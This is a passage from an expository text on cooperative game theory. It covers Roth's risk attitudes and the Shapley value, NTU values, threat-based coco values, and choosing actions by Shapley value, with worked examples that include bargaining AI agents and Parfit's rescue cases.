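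The utility scale relies on a few regularity conditions. Relabelling the agents changes nothing. Being a null player is exactly as good as being in a game where nobody can produce anything, and being able to produce one unit alone is better than being a null player. We can therefore give the null position a utility of 0 and the position of producing one unit alone a utility of 1.

Roth then distinguishes two kinds of risk. Ordinary risk comes from lotteries. An evaluator is neutral to it if, for any games v and w and any probability p,

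position i in the game pv + (1 − p)w

is exactly as good as a lottery that gives position i in v with probability p and position i in w otherwise. In the bet, this means that A does not care whether it can win 5 for certain on its own or has an even chance of being able to win 10 or nothing. Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, stresses that expected utility alone does not imply this indifference, because it does not settle how good the averaged game is. The agent with a square-root utility maximises expected utility, but it is not neutral to ordinary risk.

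Strategic risk comes from having to deal with other agents. Suppose r agents can produce one unit together, but only if they all take part. Each knows what is at stake, but not what it will get from the bargaining. Let f(r) be the sure amount that an evaluator considers as good as having one of these r positions. A single agent has nobody to bargain with, so f(1) = 1. *The Shapley group value* (2014), restating Roth's definition, calls an evaluator neutral to strategic risk if f(r) = 1/r for every r.

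Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proved that the utility of a position equals its Shapley value if and only if the evaluator is neutral to both kinds of risk. The proof uses the surpluses from the uniqueness proof:

1. Mixing a game with the null game scales it down, so neutrality to ordinary risk implies that half a game has half the utility. The same argument in reverse shows that twice a game has twice the utility.
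2. Neutrality to ordinary risk also implies that the average of two games has the average of their utilities. Doubling both sides shows that the utility of a sum is the sum of the utilities.
3. The surpluses split every game into simpler ones. In each of these, a position outside the indispensable group has a utility of 0, and a position inside it has a utility of f(s) times the surplus, where s is the group's size.

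Adding up the simpler games gives the general formula for an evaluator that is neutral to ordinary risk:

U(v, i) = Σ f(s) × (surplus of S),

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. If f(s) = 1/s, every surplus is split equally and the formula gives the Shapley value. Conversely, the Shapley value is linear and gives each of r indispensable agents 1/r, so an evaluator with this utility function is neutral to both kinds of risk.

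We can also write the formula as a weighted sum of an agent's marginal contributions. With three agents, the weight is f(1) − 2f(2) + f(3) for joining nobody, f(2) − f(3) for joining each of the others alone, and f(3) for joining both. In the programming team, the planner is needed for a pair's surplus of 30 and for the trio's surplus of 10, so the utility of its position is 30 × f(2) + 10 × f(3).

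| Evaluator | f(2) | f(3) | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts little to avoid bargaining | 0.40 | 0.20 | 14.00 | 52.00 | 10.00 |
| Uses the Banzhaf value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 17.50 | 57.50 | 12.50 |
| Neutral, uses the Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.33 | 18.33 | 58.33 | 13.33 |
| Is 90% confident in each partner | 0.90 | 0.81 | 35.10 | 83.10 | 26.10 |
| Uses the counterfactual contribution | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40.00 | 90.00 | 30.00 |

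Van den Brink and Rusinowska describe the Banzhaf value as the utility of an evaluator who is averse to strategic risk but neutral to ordinary risk. The aversion appears only in groups of three or more, since f(2) is 1/2, the neutral value. At the other extreme, an evaluator who uses the counterfactual contribution values a place in any negotiation as highly as the whole prize.

The 90 per cent row gives the planner 35.10, the same value as its beliefs gave. An agent that expects each partner to turn up with probability 0.9 values its place among r indispensable agents at 0.9 to the power r − 1, so its beliefs determine f. We therefore cannot tell from Roth's formula whether an agent with f(2) = 0.9 enjoys bargaining or trusts its partners to turn up. Ertemel notes that in 1990 Blair and McLean derived Weber's probabilistic values from an agent's subjective beliefs, so the same weights can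 be explained by either attitudes to risk or beliefs.

In some games the attitude to strategic risk has no effect on choices. Van den Brink and Rusinowska consider networks in which only pairs of agents produce a surplus. The utility of every position is then f(2) times the sum of the agent's links, so changing f(2) rescales all the utilities without changing their order. In the programming team the order of two prospects can change, because the coder has 30 units that do not depend on bargaining. For example, the neutral evaluator prefers the planner's position to a sure 16, while the first evaluator in the table prefers the sure 16.

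Roth's evaluator also expects all indispensable agents to do equally well. Ertemel drops this assumption and lets each member of a group expect a different share. Suppose the shares in every group are never negative and add up to the whole surplus. Ertemel proves that the utilities are then weighted Shapley values exactly when the ratio between any two members' shares does not depend on who else is in the group. For instance, if three members expect 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two must expect 3/5 and 2/5 without the third. (There is an exception for members who expect nothing in the larger group.) An evaluator who thinks the coder always gets twice as much as either colleague would value the coder's position at 68.33, the planner's at 12.50 and the tester's at 9.17. These values add up to 90, as the ordinary Shapley values do.

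All of these figures come from a single evaluator who compares positions. Ertemel points out that putting the positions on one scale restricts that evaluator's preferences but does not compare different agents' utilities. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, extends the analysis to bargaining without side payments and finds that the utility of a position there also depends on the agent's attitude to strategic risk.

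### How far a share can vary

Roth's f(r) describes how an agent feels about bargaining, but not how uncertain a particular game is. In *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, Kargin (2003) proposed measuring this uncertainty by the variance of what an agent adds over all joining orders.

His example is a game with three players. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 3 and 6. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 24, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 18, and all three are worth 60.

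| Player | Joining nobody | Joining one other | Joining both | Shapley value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21 or 15 | 42 | 20 | 299 |
| 2 | 3 | 24 or 12 | 39 | 20 | 230 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 or 15 | 36 | 20 | 155 |

Player 1's variance is (0² + 42²)/3 + (21² + 15²)/6 − 20² = 299. All three players have the same Shapley value, but player 1 depends most on the others. The journal version, Kargin (2005), uses the standard deviation instead, which is about 17.3, 15.2 and 12.4 for the three players.

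These figures describe real variation in payoffs only if the bargaining resembles the random joining orders. Kargin draws on models in which an agent chosen at random makes the first offer and delay reduces payoffs, which gives that agent an advantage. An agent's payoff in such models is a weighted average of its marginal contribution to a random coalition and its Shapley value. If both have a weight of one half, player 1's payoff can range from 10 to 31, and player 3's from 13 to 28.

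Adding players can increase or decrease the uncertainty. In a majority vote among an odd number N of players, where a majority is worth N, each player has a Shapley value of 1. A player adds N with probability 1/N and nothing otherwise, so the variance of the player's contribution is N − 1 (Kargin gives N), which grows with the number of players. In Kargin's economy of factory owners and workers, most large coalitions have about the same ratio of owners to workers. An additional worker therefore adds nearly the same amount to any of them, and the variance of that contribution tends to zero as the economy grows.

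An agent that dislikes strategic risk doesn't always prefer the position with the lowest variance. In Kargin's game, the utilities of the three positions under Roth's formula are 36 × f(2) + 6 × f(3), 3 + 30 × f(2) + 6 × f(3) and 6 + 24 × f(2) + 6 × f(3). An evaluator with f(2) = 0.4 and f(3) = 0.2 values them at 15.6, 16.2 and 16.8, so it prefers player 3's position, which has the lowest variance. But an evaluator who uses the Banzhaf value is also averse to strategic risk, and it values all three at 19.5, because the positions differ only in how much of their value depends on pairs and this evaluator is neutral about pairs. High variance is a useful warning that a share is insecure, but variance can't replace f as a description of the agent's preferences.

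Kargin also applies the measure to a statistical analysis of heart disease, in which smoking and three types of cholesterol share responsibility for 77 per cent of cases. Smoking's Shapley value is 0.211, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and Kargin treats the ratio of the two as a test of statistical significance. This is a mistake, because the standard deviation comes from the imaginary joining orders and would remain even with data on every patient. The variance does determine the error when an analyst estimates a Shapley value by sampling orders. For player 1, 100 independent orders would give a standard error of 1.73.

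### Should an AI agent be neutral to strategic risk?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not require either kind of neutrality, so an AI agent can maximise expected utility and still have any f. If its utility is the amount it receives, it is neutral to ordinary risk, and f(r) becomes a forecast of its average share. The forecast equals 1/r only under further assumptions, such as that the r agents are copies of one model, are assigned their roles at random, and always reach agreement. By symmetry, each can then expect 1/r. If two copies fail to agree 20 per cent of the time and three copies fail 40 per cent of the time, the correct values are f(2) = 0.4 and f(3) = 0.2. These match the first row of the table for the programming team, but here they result from accurate expectations rather than a dislike of risk.

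A better argument for ignoring the spread is that repetition reduces it. An owner who runs 100 independent negotiations of the same kind cares about the total, and the standard deviation of the average result is a tenth of that for a single negotiation. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because copies of one model may make the same mistake in the same circumstances. Their negotiations could then all fail together, and running more of them would not reduce the risk.

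Aversion can also put an agent at a disadvantage if others know about it. If an agent will settle for 40 out of 100 to avoid bargaining, a partner who knows this can offer 40 and keep 60. The partner might find out by making a series of offers or by testing another copy of the same model. This gives a designer a reason to build an agent that holds out for half, at least against partners whose alternatives are no better than its own. But an agent that must receive some minimum to finish its task may be right to take the 40, because a failed negotiation would hurt it more than giving up 10 units.

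The designer can learn an agent's attitude by offering it choices between a position and a sure amount. Ertemel shows that if the agent's preferences fit a weighted Shapley value, one indifference point for each pair of positions is enough to determine all the utilities, and the agent's choices in larger groups can then test the fit. The result assumes exact indifferences, so an experiment would also need a way to elicit the agent's valuations and handle errors in its answers.

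## Agents with different utility functions

So far, we have measured everything a coalition produced on one scale, such as parcels, points or money. When the agents have different goals, we have to add up their utilities instead. But these utilities have no common unit, so the total depends on the unit we choose for each agent.

Suppose two programs, A and B, share a computer that is free for 12 hours. Neither can run without the other's consent, so each alone has a worth of 0. A's utility is the number of hours it gets. B's is the square root of its hours, so each extra hour adds less. Their total utility is highest, at 12.25, when A gets 11.75 hours and B gets 0.25. The Shapley value gives each program half of that total, or 6.125.

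Doubling all of B's utilities doesn't change B's preferences, but it raises the largest total to 13 and gives each agent 6.5. B's 6.5 equals 3.25 on the original scale, so B's share has almost halved while A's has risen. There are also too few hours for either division. B would need 37.5 hours to reach a utility of 6.125 and 10.6 hours to reach 3.25, and A would need more than six hours in each case.

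### When agents can pay each other

Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two assumptions behind transferable utility. The rules must allow payments, and each agent's utility must equal the outcome's value to it in money plus the money it receives. Utility takes this form only if an agent that is indifferent between two packages of outcome and money stays indifferent when we add the same sum to both. The second assumption is a fair approximation when the payments are small compared with the agents' incomes, but a poor one for an agent that would pay 10 for an hour of computing if its budget were large and only 2 if it were small.

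Kaneko and Wooders show that, under uncertainty, each agent must also be risk-neutral about money. They defend this condition for agents that play many similar games and can borrow and lend, because such agents care about their average gain. Their defence doesn't apply to an agent making a single large deal.

Whether the rules allow payments can matter just as much. In one of their examples, three voters choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each get 10 from x and nothing from y, and voter 3 gets 15 from y and nothing from x. With payments, the Shapley values are 7.5, 7.5 and 5, so the majority chooses x, and voters 1 and 2 each pay 2.5 to voter 3. If the law forbids buying votes, the majority still chooses x, but voter 3 gets nothing.

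Utility can also be transferable without money. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, suggest a single prize that every agent wants, where each agent's payoff is its probability of getting the prize. One agent can then transfer, for example, ten percentage points of its probability to another.

### Finding scales that fit

In 1969 Shapley proposed a value for agents that cannot make payments, also known as the λ-transfer value. It works as follows:

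1. Choose a positive multiplier for each agent's utility.
2. Find the largest total of multiplied utilities that each coalition could reach, as if its members could pass utility to one another.
3. Calculate the Shapley values and divide each by that agent's multiplier.
4. Check whether the agents can reach these utilities without transfers. If they cannot, try other multipliers.

For the shared computer, we can keep A's multiplier at 1 and vary B's.

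| B's multiplier | Largest total | A's utility | B's utility | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.25 | 6.125 | 6.125 | 43.6 |
| 2 | 13 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 21 | 10.5 | 1.75 | 13.6 |

Only a multiplier of 4 gives a division that fits into 12 hours, with 8 for A and 4 for B. If we had started with B's utilities doubled, the right multiplier would have been 2, and the division would have been the same.

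With two agents, this procedure always gives the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over having no agreement. Here the product is 8 × 2 = 16, while a split of 9 hours and 3 hours would give 15.6.

John Harsanyi had already proposed a different value in 1963, and Salamanca (2018) describes Shapley's as a simplification of it. The two values are the same for two agents but can differ for three. Suppose A and B can agree to get 50 each. If either of them agrees with C instead, that agent gets 30 and C gets 70. An agent without a partner gets nothing, and the three together can only draw lots among these agreements. They can waste utility but not transfer it.

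Shapley's 1969 value treats every pair as worth 100, as if C could give its partner part of its 70. The three together are also worth 100, so with equal multipliers each agent gets 33.3. They can achieve this by choosing A and B's agreement with probability about 52 per cent and each of the other two agreements with probability about 24 per cent.

Harsanyi's value builds the division from dividends, which each group gives equally to its members, measured in multiplied utility. An agent's payoff in a group is the sum of its dividends from that group and from every subgroup it belongs to, and these payoffs have to be feasible for the group. A and B can get 50 each. A and C can get only 30 each, because their dividends must be equal and A can't get more than 30 from that agreement. B and C also get 30 each, because B has the same limit. The dividends from pairs therefore come to 80 for A, 80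 for B and 60 for C. This is 120 more than the 100 available, so the group of three gives each member a dividend of −40, which leaves A and B with 40 each and C with 20.

Aumann later gave six axioms for Shapley's 1969 value. A solution must exist, be efficient, and rescale when the agents' utilities are rescaled. It must also satisfy a limited form of additivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it must equal the ordinary Shapley value in games where one group is indispensable. Hart showed that the same six axioms determine Harsanyi's value when applied to a list of payoffs for every coalition instead of a single division for the whole group.

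### Would rational agents agree to this?

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, objected that both values give highly counter-intuitive results in some games, which seem inconsistent with rational play. In the game with A, B and C, for example, A and B both do best by agreeing with each other and don't need C's consent, so it is unclear why C should get anything. Wayne Shafer published further examples the same year, and Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*, replied to Roth and Shafer.

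One possible defence of C's share is that A can't be sure what B will do. If A turns down C's offer of 30, B might accept the same offer and leave A with nothing. A should hold out for 50 only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that B will too. If C's partner would get only 1 and C would get 99, A would need just over 2 per cent confidence to hold out, yet Shapley's 1969 value would still give C a third. Harsanyi's value would give C only 0.67, so the defence fits Harsanyi's value much better. Most of the debate was about Shapley's version, so Hart calculated Harsanyi's solutions for the same examples in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*.

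Harsanyi (1980) replied in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"* that cooperative solutions in general often have such difficulties, and that it is better to model the bargaining itself. *Bargaining and value* later presented such a model. It gives the Shapley value when utility is transferable, the Nash solution in pure bargaining, and the Maschler–Owen consistent value in other games.

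In the three-agent game, this value averages over which agent joins last. The last agent gets nothing, because the other two already have 100 between them and keep the split they agreed on. A and B get (50 + 30 + 0)/3 = 26.7 each, and C gets (70 + 70 + 0)/3 = 46.7. Modelling the bargaining moves the result even further from the agreement that A and B would both choose.

### Contests between coalitions

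The computer programs could only refuse consent, but agents with different goals can often harm each other. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example with two agents who can pay each other. If A works, B can choose payoffs of either 1 for A and 5 for B or 2 for A and 4 for B. If A stops working, both get nothing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined a coalition's worth as the total it can guarantee whatever the others do, which is much like assuming that an absent robot obstructs. Suppose A can guarantee 1 alone, B can guarantee 0, and together they can get 6. Their Shapley values are then 3.5 and 2.5. Now suppose that A can lose 1 by stopping work if B has picked the first option. The guarantees and Shapley values stay the same, although carrying out the threat to stop work is now worse for A. Shapley recognised in 1953 that this definition does not distinguish threats that damage only the other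 side from threats that damage both.

Kohlberg and Neyman's value, which builds on work by Nash and Harsanyi, takes the cost into account. For each coalition S, we imagine a contest against everyone else, in which each side acts as a single agent. S tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other side's, and δ(S) is the difference it can guarantee. For the grand coalition, δ(N) is simply the largest possible total. Agent i's value is

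(1/n) × Σ δᵢ,ₖ,

where k runs from 1 to n and δᵢ,ₖ is the average of δ(S) over all coalitions of k agents that include i.

If A works, it ends up 4 or 2 behind B. By stopping, it can guarantee a tie, so δ(A) = 0 and each agent gets (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If stopping can reduce A's payoff by 1, then δ(A) = −1, so A gets 2.5 and B gets 3.5.

Five axioms determine this value. Four adapt efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom to games with actions. The fifth, balanced threats, gives every agent zero if δ(S) is zero for every coalition, including the grand coalition. Kohlberg and Neyman also prove that no agent gets less than it could guarantee by itself.

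With two agents, the value equals the coco (cooperative-competitive) value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai described in 2013. It gives each agent half of the largest total, plus or minus half of the difference from the contest. Both values assume transferable utility. For bargaining when utilities are on arbitrary scales, *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) shows that the Nash solution is the only one that follows changes of scale and meets an analogous coco axiom.

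The contests matter more in larger groups. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes a game in which three agents each receive 1, but A can reduce everyone's payoff to 0. For example, A might control the switch of a service that all three use.

| Coalition | δ |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B, or C | −1 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 |

A's Shapley value is (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33. B and C each have a value of (−1 + 0.5 + 3)/3 = 0.83. In effect, B and C each transfer 0.17 to A in return for A leaving the switch alone.

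As the number of users grows, A's value approaches a quarter of the total output. Kohlberg and Neyman apply this to a regulator who can withhold approval from a whole industry. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 per cent of the output, compared with 8.5 per cent if approval from either is enough. A single regulator's position loses three quarters of its value if the regulator expects a penalty equal to half of the lost output for refusing approval without good reason.

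### Paying for the power to harm

These figures are useful for predicting bribes but less attractive as a rule for dividing gains. In the Alignment Forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects that agents who expect to use the coco value have a reason to invent ever nastier ways of hurting each other. If A acquires a way to hurt B that costs A nothing and that B would pay $1,000 to avoid, A can demand $500 for not using it.

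The coco value follows from a set of axioms, including that an agent never loses by gaining an extra action. Diffractor rejects this axiom because of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel has an advantage, because any sensible opponent will swerve, so gaining the ability to steer would leave that driver worse off.

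Diffractor instead changes what happens if the talks fail. The agents fall back on a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent would gain by ignoring it. If the talks succeed, the agents maximise their total and split the gain over this fallback equally. In the earlier example, A always does better by working, so the fallback is 1 for A and 5 for B. This adds up to 6, which is already the maximum, so there is no gain to split and B pays A nothing.

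The main difficulty is that a game can have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no rule for choosing one. For example, A is indifferent to carrying out the $1,000 threat, so carrying it out is also an equilibrium, and with that as the fallback, A still gets $500. The method excludes the threat only if carrying it out would leave A worse off.

In larger groups, it is also unclear whether a coalition should face one united opponent or many separate ones. Ray and Vohra (2024) limit coalitions' power in another way. They treat what a coalition could get as a constraint on the bargain instead of subtracting it before the split. Suppose three agents can produce 30 together, two of them could produce 18 without the third, and no other coalition can produce anything. The Shapley values are 13, 13 and 4. Under Ray and Vohra's approach, each agent gets 10, because an equal split gives the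 pair 20, which already satisfies the constraint that they get at least 18.

In a more elaborate proposal from the Forum discussions, a coin toss decides which agent moves first. The first mover commits to an action and gets the most it could extract from an opponent who responds selfishly unless paid to do otherwise. The other agent gets the rest of the largest possible total. The $1,000 threat is then worthless, because it lowers the total and B's best alternative by the same amount. A can still profit from a threat to harm B only if B responds in ways A dislikes, but the profit no longer grows in proportion to the harm.

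A reader of Diffractor's post defended threats by arguing that agents are free to choose any policy, including always driving straight in Chicken. If so, the contests behind the coco value are not absurd. This is a reason to count threats when predicting what agents that can commit will get. It is a weaker reason for a designer to adopt the coco value, because others have less incentive to develop threats against agents that won't give in to them.

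### Impact and bargaining shares

In the shared service example, A's impact on the total is 0 if the service would stay on without A, and 3 if it would go off. B and C have no impact in either case, because they take no action that affects the total. The bargaining shares of 1.33 for A and 0.83 each for B and C therefore do not measure impact.

When agents have different goals, an evaluator can still measure their impact by judging every coalition's results with a single utility function of its own. Suppose a foundation funds both laboratories in the computer example, and values the results of A's 8 hours at 8 and those of B's 4 hours at 6. Neither laboratory could have run its program without the other's consent, so each has a Shapley value of 7. B's Shapley value is higher than the value of its own results, but it doesn't have to be provided as computer hours, so it doesn't matter whether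 enough hours are available. Doubling the scale of the foundation's utility function would double both Shapley values and leave their ratio unchanged.

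## Choosing actions by their Shapley value

Agents who share a single utility function over all outcomes can also use it to decide what to do next. In his 2019 post, Sempere recommends choosing the actions with the highest Shapley value per unit of money spent, and claims that if every agent does this, the group gets the most value for its money. The claim is true of the post's examples, but only because the agents in them all have equally good alternatives.

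### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. The joint project achieves nothing if it gets only half its budget. The table uses actual-policy worth and assumes that an absent donor gives nothing. Alice's figure comes first in each pair.

| Alice funds | Bob funds | Total | Counterfactual contributions | Shapley values |
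|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Joint project | 15 | 15 and 15 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| Separate project | Joint project | 10 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Joint project | Separate project | 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Separate project | Separate project | 20 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

Alice's separate project gives her a Shapley value of 10 whatever Bob does, and the joint project gives her at most 7.5. The same is true for Bob. Two Shapley maximisers therefore fund separate projects and reach the best possible total of 20.

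Counterfactual maximisers can end up with a total value of either 15, if both fund the joint project, or 20, if each funds their own. If Alice expects Bob to fund the joint project, she adds 15 by joining him and 10 by funding her own, so she joins. If she expects him to fund his own, she adds nothing by choosing the joint project, so she funds hers. Both outcomes are pure Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by switching alone. If Alice is unsure what Bob will do, the joint project maximises her expected contribution when she is more than two thirds confident that he will choose it too.

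Sempere writes that donors who maximise their counterfactual impact would end up with 15. This claim is too strong for donors who decide separately, but it is a fair criticism of donors who talk first and each want the highest score, because both score 15 on the joint project and 10 on the separate ones. Donors who talk first and want the highest total would choose the separate projects.

In a larger example of the same pattern, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone, for a total of 200. Each person's Shapley value from joining is at most 5, so Shapley maximisers work alone. A counterfactual maximiser joins only if the chance that all nineteen others will join is above 10 per cent. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to join, each must have about an 89 per cent chance of joining.

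### Unequal alternatives

Now suppose the joint project is worth 18, Alice's separate project 10 and Bob's separate project 5. The donors do best by funding the joint project. But Alice's Shapley value is 9 if she joins and 10 if she doesn't, so she funds her own project. Bob can't fund the joint project alone, so he funds his own, and the total is 15 instead of 18.

This is the only equilibrium for Shapley maximisers. Counterfactual maximisers could also get stuck at 15, but if they reach the joint project, neither will leave it. If Alice left, her contribution would fall from 18 to 10.

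The Shapley values always add up to the total, so any change that raises every agent's value must raise the total. But a change that raises one agent's value can reduce the others' by more, as when Alice gains 1 by leaving and Bob loses 4. This conflict can't arise in Sempere's examples. If n agents are all indispensable to a project worth V and each has an alternative worth a, each prefers the project when V/n is greater than a, which is the same as V being greater than na, the combined value of the alternatives.

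With more agents, the loss can be much larger. Suppose a project worth 100 needs all ten of its members, and only one of them has an alternative, a job worth 11. That person's Shapley value from the project is 10, so if they maximise their Shapley value, they take the job, and the total value drops from 100 to 11.

In an informal proof of his claim, Sempere treats every dollar as an agent and assumes that projects with a higher Shapley value per dollar get funding first, which he says maximises the total. In the example with unequal alternatives, Alice's project is worth 10 units per $1,000, the joint project 9 and Bob's project 5. The first $1,000 therefore goes to Alice's project. The remaining $1,000 is not enough for the joint project, so it goes to Bob's, and the total is again 15. Ranking projects this way works if every dollar adds a fixed amount regardless of where the other dollars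 go, but not if a project needs a minimum sum.

Alice would stay if Bob could pass her some of his share. Any transfer between 1 and 4 makes both better off than with separate projects. A transfer of 2.5 splits the gain from cooperation equally, leaving Alice with 11.5 and Bob with 6.5. These are also the Shapley values under best-option worth, in which Alice alone is worth 10, Bob alone 5 and the pair 18.

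In his 2020 post, Sempere suggests a market for such transfers, in which the parties buy and sell certificates for their shares of impact. He applies it to a dilemma that the charity evaluator GiveWell described in 2014. A donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted SCI to raise $6 million, but the donor wanted it to raise up to $8 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend that others give about $1 million less, and SCI would still end up with about $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would get about $7 million.

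Under the proposal, the donor gives $500,000 to SCI and uses the other $500,000 to buy GiveWell's share of the credit for that gift. GiveWell passes this money to GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity that it prefers to SCI once SCI has $6 million. The even split assumes that the donor would have achieved nothing without GiveWell's research. Sempere notes that certificates for counterfactual contributions would lead to a very similar result, so the bargain depends more on the opportunity to trade than on the measure of impact.

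### When another agent has already committed

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in a comment that Sempere quotes. In the original example, suppose that Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can now complete it and create 15 units, or fund her own project and create 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 if she completes the joint project and 10 if she funds her own, so if she maximises her Shapley value, she will fund her own project and predictably make the world worse. If she maximised her counterfactual impact instead, she would correctly complete the joint project.

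Ord proposed a hybrid in which only agents whose decisions are still "live" count as players and everyone else's choices are part of the environment. Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only player, and her value is 15 or 10. Ord would also treat Bob's choice as part of the environment if Bob had not yet decided but was certain, for family reasons, to support the joint project.

Sempere replies that this is a dispute about decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes and treats whatever the agent cannot affect as fixed. Sempere prefers updateless decision theory and its relatives. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned what the others had done, because they may have predicted its policy and acted accordingly. If Bob knows that Alice completes any project he starts, he can direct her money to his favourite cause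 by paying first. Sempere warns that the hybrid would expose Alice to blackmail and encourage races to commit.

How good this reply is depends on why Bob committed. If Alice always follows, the total is 15. If she always funds her own project and Bob, foreseeing this, funds his, the total is 20. If he pays for the joint project anyway, it is 10. Let q be the probability that Bob adjusts to Alice's policy. Refusing to follow then has an expected total of

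20q + 10(1 − q),

which is greater than 15 when q is greater than one half. A donor with family reasons has a q of 0, and Alice should follow. A donor who pays early to steer her money has a q close to 1, and she should refuse. Repetition can have the same effect without any unusual decision theory. If refusal costs Alice and Bob one year at 10 but gives them 20 in every later year, it beats following after two years.

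These figures are all totals, calculated without Shapley values. An updateless agent that wants the highest total would choose the same policy, while a Shapley maximiser refuses even when q is 0. If the joint project is worth 18, the updateless argument no longer supports refusal, because following gives 18, while refusing gives 15 if Bob adjusts and 10 if he doesn't. Alice would still refuse if she were maximising her Shapley value.

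Sempere suggests that people apply the hybrid according to their own decision theory. A causal decision theorist would include only agents they can causally affect, while an updateless decision theorist might also include some who have already decided. This determines who counts as a player, but it doesn't help when Alice and Bob are both undecided and the joint project is worth 18, because Alice still prefers 10 to 9. When only one agent is still undecided, its Shapley value is its effect on the total. The hybrid also makes an agent's value depend on who moved first, which Sempere wanted to avoid.

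### Parfit's rescue missions

Ord suspected that the Shapley value would do badly on some of the cases in Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*. One view Parfit criticizes there is the share-of-the-total view, on which each member of a group does an equal share of the group's total good.

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, the narrator and three others can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. The narrator could instead save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would then take the narrator's place on the platform. In total, 110 people are saved if the narrator leaves and 100 if the narrator stays. But on the share-of-the-total view, the narrator should stay, because the narrator's share is 25 lives for staying and 10 for leaving.

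In the Second Rescue Mission, there is no fifth person, and the narrator could leave to save fifty people alone. Leaving saves only fifty people instead of a hundred, but the narrator's share is 50 for leaving and 25 for staying. The share-of-the-total view is wrong again, this time because it favors leaving.

Choosing by Shapley value leads to both errors again if we use actual-policy worth and assume that the fifth person does nothing when the narrator stays. Four indispensable rescuers who save a hundred people each have a Shapley value of 25. Sempere enters different worths into his calculator, and therefore reports that the Shapley value handles both missions correctly.

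| Mission | Narrator's choice | Lives saved | Shapley value, actual-policy worth | Shapley value, Sempere's worths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stay | 100 | 25 | 26 |
| First | Leave | 110 | 10 | 28 |
| Second | Stay | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Second | Leave | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For the First Rescue Mission, Sempere values every group of four at 100 and every smaller group that includes the narrator at 10. The narrator adds 10 when joining first, second or third, and 100 when joining fourth. Joining fifth adds nothing if all five together are worth 100, and 10 if they are worth 110. The averages are 130/5 = 26 and 140/5 = 28. For the Second Rescue Mission, every group of fewer than four that includes the narrator is worth 50. The narrator adds 50 when joining first, second or third, and either 100 or 50 when joining fourth, so the averages are (150 + 100)/4 = 62.5 and (150 + 50)/4 = 50.

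In both missions, only v(N) differs between the narrator's two options. When every smaller coalition's worth stays fixed, changing v(N) changes each agent's Shapley value by 1/n of that amount. The 10 extra lives in the First Rescue Mission add 10/5 = 2 to each agent's value, and the 50 extra lives in the Second add 50/4 = 12.5. The Shapley value therefore ranks the options in the same order as the total does, whatever worths we choose for the smaller coalitions. Choosing by Shapley value would also keep Alice in the joint project worth 18, because her value is 11.5 if she stays and 10 if she leaves. But an agent has to know the total under each option to use this method, and it could then choose the higher total without calculating any shares.

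We can also get the right answer in the First Rescue Mission by counting the fifth person's conditional plan to take the narrator's place as part of that person's policy. If the narrator intends to stay, a coalition saves the miners when it contains the three other rescuers and either the narrator or the fifth person. The narrator then makes the difference only when the narrator joins fourth and the fifth person joins last. This happens in 6 of the 120 joining orders, so the narrator's Shapley value from staying is 5. Leaving is worth 10, so the narrator correctly chooses to leave.

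This success depends on the numbers. If the narrator could save only four people elsewhere, leaving would still be better, since 104 people would be saved instead of 100, but staying would have the higher Shapley value, 5 against 4. The success also depends on whom the fifth person would replace, and Parfit mentions only the narrator. If the fifth person would stand in for any of the four, then any four of the five are enough, staying has a Shapley value of 20, and choosing by Shapley value again means staying. The counterfactual contribution of staying is 0 under either plan, though an evaluator who ignored the plan would calculate 100 and also get the wrong answer.

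In Parfit's Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform although four would be enough. Sempere gives each a fifth of the credit if all five saw the opportunity at the same time. If the fifth joined after seeing the other four, the first four get a quarter each and the fifth gets nothing. Zero is the right value for a latecomer to use when choosing what to do, but it assumes the first four are already committed, as Ord's hybrid does. When all five decide together, each has a Shapley value of 20 for staying, so none would leave to save ten people elsewhere.

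### Giving agents their utility functions

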